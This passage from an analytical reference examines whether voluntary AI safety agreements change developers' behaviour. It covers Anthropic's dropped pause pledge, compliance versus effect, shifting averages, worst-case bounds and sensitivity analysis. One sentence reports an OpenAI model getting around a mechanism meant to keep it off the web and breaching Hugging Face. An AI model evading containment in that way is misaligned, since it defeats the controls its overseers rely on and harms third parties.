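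The text doesn't name any other agreement as its model, and Chinese law already required security assessments, so some of the overlap may have originated in China. The Chinese companies left out the most demanding promise made in Seoul, to hold back a model whose risks they can't control. By June 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not published safety frameworks. The Chinese companies seem to have copied the wording of the Western agreements more than the practices, so their imitation probably hides little of those agreements' effect.

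Companies also copy each other's policies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. This claim makes Anthropic look good, and Google DeepMind's framework came out eight months later. All three companies had also made the White House commitments by then, so they may have been responding to the same pressure.

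Anthropic has since put a form of imitation into its policy. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match or exceed it, even if the competitor doesn't belong to any agreement. Safer practices can therefore spread from non-signatories to signatories as well, which makes it harder to treat the two groups as separate.

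Evidence of pressure from customers is more indirect. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the startup AIUC released a standard for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large American companies. If those large companies start asking their suppliers for such audits, AI developers will have a reason to be audited whether or not they have signed a voluntary agreement.

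### The retreat from pledges to pause

An agreement can also change when its signatories rewrite the promises it relies on. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, under which each company sets its own thresholds.

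The finding needs checking against the companies' documents, because the Institute isn't a neutral observer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share those concerns.

The finding holds for Anthropic. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company originally said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".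 An appendix describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour affects what Anthropic will do. The last row of the table shows a situation that the appendix doesn't cover.

| Situation | Promise to delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Yes, until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
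| All competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk | Yes, until Anthropic at least matches them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Not necessarily, but a significant effort to match it |
| A close race against a competitor with weak safeguards | None |

In the first two rows, the policy says that Anthropic "will delay", which is a stronger commitment than the "consideration" of a pause that one of the Institute's reviewers described as all that remains. But an unconditional pledge would have mattered most in a close race with careless rivals, because that is when stopping would hurt the company most.

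The evidence on the other three companies is thinner, because the Institute's summary attributes the details to a single reviewer. In that reviewer's judgement, OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also backslid. The first claim is supported by OpenAI's April 2025 announcement that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge any such change.

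### The companies' reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

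Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, for example, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Later thresholds would also have required some safeguards that might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

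Pausing alone may still reduce risk, although the argument about competition is reasonable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each put half of their computing power into making models more capable. If one of them cuts this share almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from an assumed 75% to 57%. If all three make the same cut, it falls to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would. The model leaves out some of what worries Anthropic, such as a loss of influence over policy.

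According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both still endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Their support was conditional on developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify. The only company reply in the Axios article came from Mistral, which said that the Index penalises developers who release their models openly and didn't mention pauses.

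People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee, says that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. If even close observers disagreed about what the pledge required, a study that recorded it simply as a promise to pause would have overstated its stringency from the start.

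### Staying compliant by lowering the standard

Suppose a company promises to meet a standard of 80, but its practices score 75, so it is breaking its promise. If it lowers the standard to 70, it complies without having improved anything, and its practices can then slip to 72 without a breach. A study that measured only compliance would count this as progress.

A company can have good reasons to loosen a pledge. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month, so the standard became easier to meet just as the company had to meet it. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting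 access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one made little difference. That may well be correct, but an outsider who checked only whether Anthropic met its standard wouldn't know that the standard had changed.

A revision can also tighten some parts of a policy while loosening others. The version that dropped the unconditional pause also required the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. By 8 July 2026 the policy had reached Version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence five weeks earlier, so even its July report described a policy that was about to change.

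A regression that marks a company as a signatory in every year after it signs treats the promise as constant. If the promise weakens, the estimate averages the effects of the stronger and weaker versions, so it probably understates the effect of the original terms and overstates the effect of the current ones. To avoid this, researchers could score each dated version of a company's policy against the same criteria, such as the 65 that Stelling and colleagues used, and separately record whether the company kept to the version in force at the time. In the example above, the first measure would fall from 80 to 70, while the second would change from breach to compliance.

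Weakened pledges can also distort comparisons of safety scores, in the opposite direction from compliance figures, because only a company that has made a pledge can be marked down for weakening it. Reviewers who penalise Anthropic for loosening its promise to pause cannot do the same to DeepSeek, which never published one. This makes the Seoul commitments look less effective than they are, at least if a weakened pledge is still better than none.

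The new laws could encourage further retreats, because California's fines for breaking a published framework give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic didn't give this as a reason for its February changes, although they came less than two months after the law took effect. The law also makes some retreats easier to see, because large developers must publish the new version of their framework and a justification within 30 days of making a material change.

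### When every leading American developer signs

The White House accord of September 2026 combines most of these problems. All five American developers in the AI Safety Index signed it on the same day. The four companies in the Index that didn't sign are Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so comparing signatories with non-signatories now means comparing American companies with foreign ones.

In the July 2026 scores, the five future signatories averaged 1.78 and the other four 0.64, a gap of 1.15 points before rounding (calculated for this reference). The accord can't have caused any of that gap, because the evidence behind the scores was almost four months old when the companies signed. If the next edition shows a similar gap, someone could easily mistake it for an effect of the accord.

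Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign, are the only obvious American comparison group. But there are only two of them, and the Index doesn't grade either. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. Both sell their partners' models, so any improvement the accord caused at OpenAI or Anthropic would partly reach them too.

The signatories can be compared with their own past, but Basu described the accord as a response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". In one of these, an OpenAI model got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the web and breached the AI company Hugging Face, according to Deutscher. Incidents would probably fall in early 2027 even if the accord had done nothing, as they would for a company that signs after a scandal.

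Deutscher reports that the six signatories had already adopted several of the accord's measures. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord's internal controls and outside audits also appear in state and draft federal rules. New York's law takes effect the day after the signatories' deadline for setting up internal monitoring teams, so researchers will struggle to separate the law's effects from the accord's.

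Gan notes that the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so researchers may not see the most useful evidence either. Gan also notes that the accord sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, developers required to put more effort into safety respond by speeding up their other research. Raising the share of computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25% only lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, because developers use more of their remaining computing power to race. If real companies behave this way, better audit results could overstate how much safer the accord has made the industry.

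The best remaining comparison may be between signatories that had to change a lot and those that had to change little. If the accord works, Meta's auditing should improve more than Anthropic's, because Meta started further behind. But companies that start far behind often catch up anyway, as the dirtier chemical companies did, so this alone would be weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if Meta caught up on audits but not on practices the accord leaves out, such as whistleblower protection.

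## What averages and correlations can and cannot show

Most public claims about voluntary agreements rest on simpler evidence than matched pairs or difference-in-differences, such as a compliance rate, an average score, or a gap between signatories and other companies. These figures can be useful, but none measures an agreement's effect.

### Compliance is not an effect

Suppose company A promises to run 10 safety tests and runs all 10, as it would have done anyway. Company B promises 40 tests and runs 25, but would have run only 5 without the promise. The agreement led to 20 extra tests at B, even though B broke its promise, and none at A, which complied fully.

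Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, adds to Downs and colleagues' examples of high compliance with little effect. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so reported compliance was nearly perfect, though the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states complied with many environmental treaties simply because their economies had collapsed and their factories were polluting less.

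Companies may also comply more because someone asks about their compliance. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 White House signatories scored zero on protecting their model weights. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed how they protected theirs. The two studies covered different companies and asked different questions. Wan and colleagues also say that their index led some companies to publish more, so it would be a mistake to credit the White House commitments with the whole improvement.

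### Averages change when membership changes

Suppose four signatories score 80, 70, 70 and 60, an average of 70. Four other companies score 40, 40, 20 and 20, an average of 30. The two companies that score 40 then sign. The signatories' average falls to 60 and the other companies' average falls to 20, although no company's score has changed. If the two companies later withdrew, the averages would rise back to 70 and 30.

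The White House scores show the same pattern. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%. Adding the eight that signed in September lowers the average to 56.0% (calculated for this reference), and adding Apple lowers it to 53.3%. All the scores come from a single assessment, so the lower averages do not show that signatories became less careful over time.

Changes in which companies were scored also exaggerated a fall in transparency. The average on the Foundation Model Transparency Index dropped from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. But four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition were not in the 2024 edition, and they averaged only 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49.2 and the fall roughly half as large (both figures calculated for this reference).

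Wan and colleagues dealt with this by also following the nine companies that appeared in both editions. Seven of the nine scored lower in 2025, including Meta, which lost 29 points, and Mistral, which lost 37. The change in which companies the index covered therefore doesn't explain the whole decline. The index's questions also changed, so some of the remaining decline may be unrelated to the companies' behaviour.

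### A gap between groups says little about one company

Signatories to the EU Code led non-signatories by 11.2 points on the 2025 Transparency Index. But Wan and colleagues believe the Code did not affect how much the companies disclosed, because it came out midway through their work. One of them had helped write the Code, so they had no obvious reason to play down its effect. If they are right, the whole gap comes from differences between the companies that signing did not cause.

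A gap in averages is also a poor guide to any single company. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 scores cover four full EU signatories and five other companies. If each signatory is paired with each of the other companies, the signatory scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, by this reference's count. The exceptions are all due to Mistral, which scores below all five of the other companies. A customer who chose Mistral because signatories are safer on average would be relying on the other three signatories' records.

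Signing doesn't guarantee that a company has kept even its most easily checked promise, which is to publish a safety framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 companies that had joined the Seoul commitments by then had not published one. Stelling and colleagues scored only the twelve that had, so their results may overstate how well the signatories perform as a group.

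Executives' public statements are no more reliable a guide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

### No gap does not mean no effect

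An agreement can work even if signatories score no better than non-signatories. Weak companies may have joined and caught up with the rest, or non-signatories may have copied the signatories. The measure may also miss the improvement.

The British scheme Cyber Essentials shows how two of these problems can arise together. Since 2014 it has certified organisations that adopt five basic protections, such as firewalls and prompt security updates, against common cyberattacks. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Both groups were similarly confident about their security, which might suggest that certification achieved little.

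Pye Tait Consulting attributed the similarity to overconfidence. Some certificate holders said in interviews that the process had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. This explanation is plausible, although it favours the scheme and the government department responsible for the scheme paid for the evaluation. Confidence is a poor measure of security, because an organisation that has never looked for weaknesses may feel just as secure as one that has fixed them. The comparison group had also received some of the scheme's benefit, because 13% of the uncertified organisations had used its published guidance.

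### Membership as a predictor

In the October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark, Britain's cyber security minister, reported that organisations certified under Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security. The figure doesn't prove this, because certified organisations may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure", as Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation noted. Certificate holders told the evaluators that they would very likely have adopted the protections anyway.

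Insurers can still use the figure. Suppose 10 in 100 uncertified customers make a claim each year, compared with 1 in 100 certified customers. An insurer can reasonably charge certified customers less even if the certificate has no effect, because it only needs to know who is likely to claim. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs to know why certified customers claim less. If the only reason is that they were already more careful, forcing careless organisations to get certified might prevent few attacks.

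Buyers and regulators use membership in much the same way. Among the certificate holders in Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 61% were more likely to choose a certified supplier. The European Commission expects to ask companies that haven't signed the EU Code for more information, because it will understand less about how they comply with the law. This is a sensible use of limited staff, whether or not signing the Code improves companies' behaviour.

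A signature is a useful predictor of whether a company is careful if joining is hard for careless companies. Suppose half of 100 companies are careful. If 45 of the 50 careful companies sign and only 15 of the 50 careless ones do, 75% of signatories are careful, compared with 12.5% of non-signatories. If checks then lapse and the number of careless signatories rises to 40, only 53% of signatories are careful, which is close to the 50% share among all companies.

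Cyber Essentials offers some evidence that buyers trust a label more when it requires independent testing. For the basic certificate, a certification body reviews the firm's self-assessment, while the "Plus" version adds independent testing. In the survey, 48% of certificate holders said they saved time on security checks when a supplier had the basic certificate, and 59% said so for Plus. These self-reports show how buyers use the labels, but not how well the labels predict attacks.

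A label can also become less informative as the rewards for holding it grow. When Cyber Essentials certificate holders gave their main reason for first joining, the most common answer, at 35%, was that government contracts required it. An organisation that joins for a contract may have less interest in security than one that joins by choice. If the checks are sound, the certificate would still show that the organisation had the five protections, but it would be weaker evidence that the organisation is careful in general.

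To sign the EU Code, a company only has to submit a form signed by a senior executive, so how much a signature predicts depends on the AI Office's monitoring. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the Seoul signatories as "self-selected participants" and argues that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow. A signature from 2024 may therefore predict less each year, even if no careless company joins.

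A customer can't use the White House accord of September 2026 to choose between the five American developers in the AI Safety Index, because all five signed it. Even when only some companies have signed an agreement, a customer with reliable test results for each model has little reason to check who signed.

### Worst-case bounds

A study that can't estimate an agreement's effect can still report the range of effects that fit the data. For example, the July 2023 White House signatories averaged 69 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average without the agreement, the counterfactual *C*, is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 100. The effect on signatories therefore lies between 69 − 100 = −31 and 69 − 0 = +69.

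*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity like this "partially identified", meaning that the data fit more than one value. The statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for missing survey answers in 1953 but gave up on them because they were often too wide to be useful. The economist Charles Manski later applied such bounds to cause and effect.

These bounds are always 100 points wide on this scale, and they always include zero because the signatories' average can't fall outside the scale. Only further assumptions or different data can narrow them.

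*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes two common assumptions. One is that signing never lowers a company's score. Under that assumption, the signatories would have averaged at most 69 without the agreement, so the effect lies between 0 and +69. The lower bound of zero comes entirely from the assumption, so it isn't evidence that the agreement is harmless. The assumption can also be wrong, as the study that linked Responsible Care to higher pollution suggests.

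The other assumption is that signatories would have scored at least as well as the other companies even without signing. If so, the observed gap is an upper limit on the effect of signing. Unlike the White House scores, the Transparency Index covers non-signatories. On that index, signatories to the EU Code averaged 45.0 and the other companies averaged 33.8. The ranges below were calculated for this reference.

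| Assumptions | Possible effect on signatories' transparency scores |
|---|---|
| None | −55 to +45 |
| Signing never lowers a score | 0 to +45 |
| Signing never lowers a score, and signatories would have scored at least as well as the others anyway | 0 to +11.2 |
| Signing never lowers a score, and signatories would have scored no better than the others anyway | +11.2 to +45 |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions like this and reporting how much each one narrows the range. Readers can then see which assumptions a conclusion depends on. The last two rows use the same scores but make opposite assumptions about who joins, and the only effect consistent with both is +11.2. The researchers believed that the Code had not yet affected disclosure, which fits the third row but not the fourth.

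Earlier scores can narrow the range too. The three companies that signed the whole EU Code and have scores from before and after averaged 2.17 on the AI Safety Index in July 2025 and 2.32 a year later. Because the scale runs from 0 to 4.3, the Code's effect on their average lies between −1.98 and +2.32 without any assumptions. xAI's score fell by 0.58 points that year. If the three companies' average would have moved by no more than that in either direction without the Code, the effect lies between −0.43 and +0.73 (calculated for this reference). That rules out very large effects, but the Code could still have lowered their scores or raised them considerably.

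### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers take an estimate that assumes no hidden differences between signatories and other companies, and then ask how large a hidden difference would have to be to erase the result.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a form of sensitivity analysis for matched pairs. It uses a number called gamma (Γ), the largest factor by which two matched companies' odds of signing could differ because of something unmeasured. A company's odds are its chance of signing divided by its chance of not signing. A gamma of 1 means no hidden difference in the odds, while a gamma of 2 means one company's odds could be up to twice the other's.

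Suppose researchers match 20 pairs of companies and the signatory scores higher in 15 of them. If signing had no effect and there were no hidden differences, each pair would be like a coin toss, and 15 or more wins would happen 2.1% of the time. But if committed leaders make a company both safer and likelier to sign, the signatory's chance of being the higher scorer could be as high as:

**Γ / (1 + Γ)**

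At a gamma of 1.2, this chance is about 55%, and the signatory would score higher in 15 or more of the 20 pairs just over 5% of the time. A hidden difference that small is enough to make the result no longer significant at the usual 5% level. If the signatory had scored higher in 18 of the pairs, the result would stay significant up to a gamma of about 2.5.

*Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) applied the method to Chilean pupils and found that repeating a school year made them less likely to repeat another later. The result held up to a gamma of 1.34, which isn't very reassuring if, for example, parents' attitudes could easily change the odds of repeating a year by a third.

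The method may be too pessimistic because it allows for the worst hidden difference in every pair at once. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) discusses alternatives for cases where only a few pairs are badly matched, but they would be little help with AI developers because there are too few companies to match. At least five pairs are needed to meet the 5% standard. Even if the signatory scored higher in all five, the result would no longer meet that standard at a gamma of just over 1.2.

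For regressions, many researchers use a method by the economist Emily Oster. They often take comfort when an estimated effect barely changes after they control for features such as size and home country. *Electoral Crime Under Democracy* (2019) explains Oster's objection that this is reassuring only if the controls also explain much of the variation in the outcome. An approximate version of the correction is:

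**Adjusted gap = b₂ − δ(b₁ − b₂)(Rmax − R₂) / (R₂ − R₁)**

Here *b*₁ is the gap before adding controls and *b*₂ is the gap afterwards. *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the shares of the variation in scores that the regression explains before and after, and *R*max is the share it would explain if it also included every relevant hidden feature. Delta (*δ*) is how strongly the hidden features are related to signing, compared with the measured ones.

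Suppose adding controls reduces a gap from 20 points to 14 and raises the share of variation explained from 20% to 50%, and that *R*max is 80%. If hidden features matter as much as measured ones (*δ* = 1), the adjusted gap is 8 points. Erasing the gap would take a *δ* of about 2.3. If the same controls had raised the share explained only to 30%, a *δ* of about 0.5 would erase it, even though the gap shrank by the same 6 points.

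Researchers often treat a result as robust if *δ* would have to be at least 1 to erase it. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) shows that assuming *δ* is exactly 1 is a problem because hidden features might push in the opposite direction from measured ones. If *δ* can be anything from −1 to 1, the adjusted gap in the example ranges from 8 to 20 points, so the 14-point estimate could be too high or too low.

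The data can't show which *δ* is right. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that data alone can't even refute the assumption that hidden features cause no bias at all. Someone who thinks leaders' commitment to safety matters far more than a firm's size or home country should want a result to hold even when *δ* is well above 1.

### Which claims the current data support

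The table applies these points to the AI evidence available by December 2026.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Do current AI data supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories keep their promises | Proof of what each company did, checked against the terms it accepted | Partly. Public documents cover some promises well, but say little about the security of model weights |
| Signatories score higher than other companies | Scores for both groups on the same criteria, without points for signing | Mostly, for nine developers, but the scores depend heavily on disclosure |
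| Better performers were likelier to sign | Scores from before anyone signed | Yes for the EU Code, but for only seven companies, and home country may explain much of it |
| Better performers prefer stricter agreements | Earlier scores for companies that could choose between agreements of different stringency | No. Different companies had the chance to join each agreement |
| Signing made signatories safer | A credible estimate of how they would have behaved otherwise | No. Estimates for the EU Code change sign with small changes in method |
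| An agreement had no effect | An estimate precise enough to rule out a worthwhile effect, and evidence that non-signatories did not copy | No |
| A signature predicts performance | A pattern that holds for companies and years not used to find it | Weakly. The pattern exists in small samples, and nobody has tested it on new companies |
| A particular signatory is safe | Direct evidence about that company's models and practices | Not from its signature. Outside tests cover some risks |
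| Compulsory terms would improve the companies that refused | Evidence from reluctant companies that had to comply | Not yet. The EU could begin fining companies only in August 2026 |
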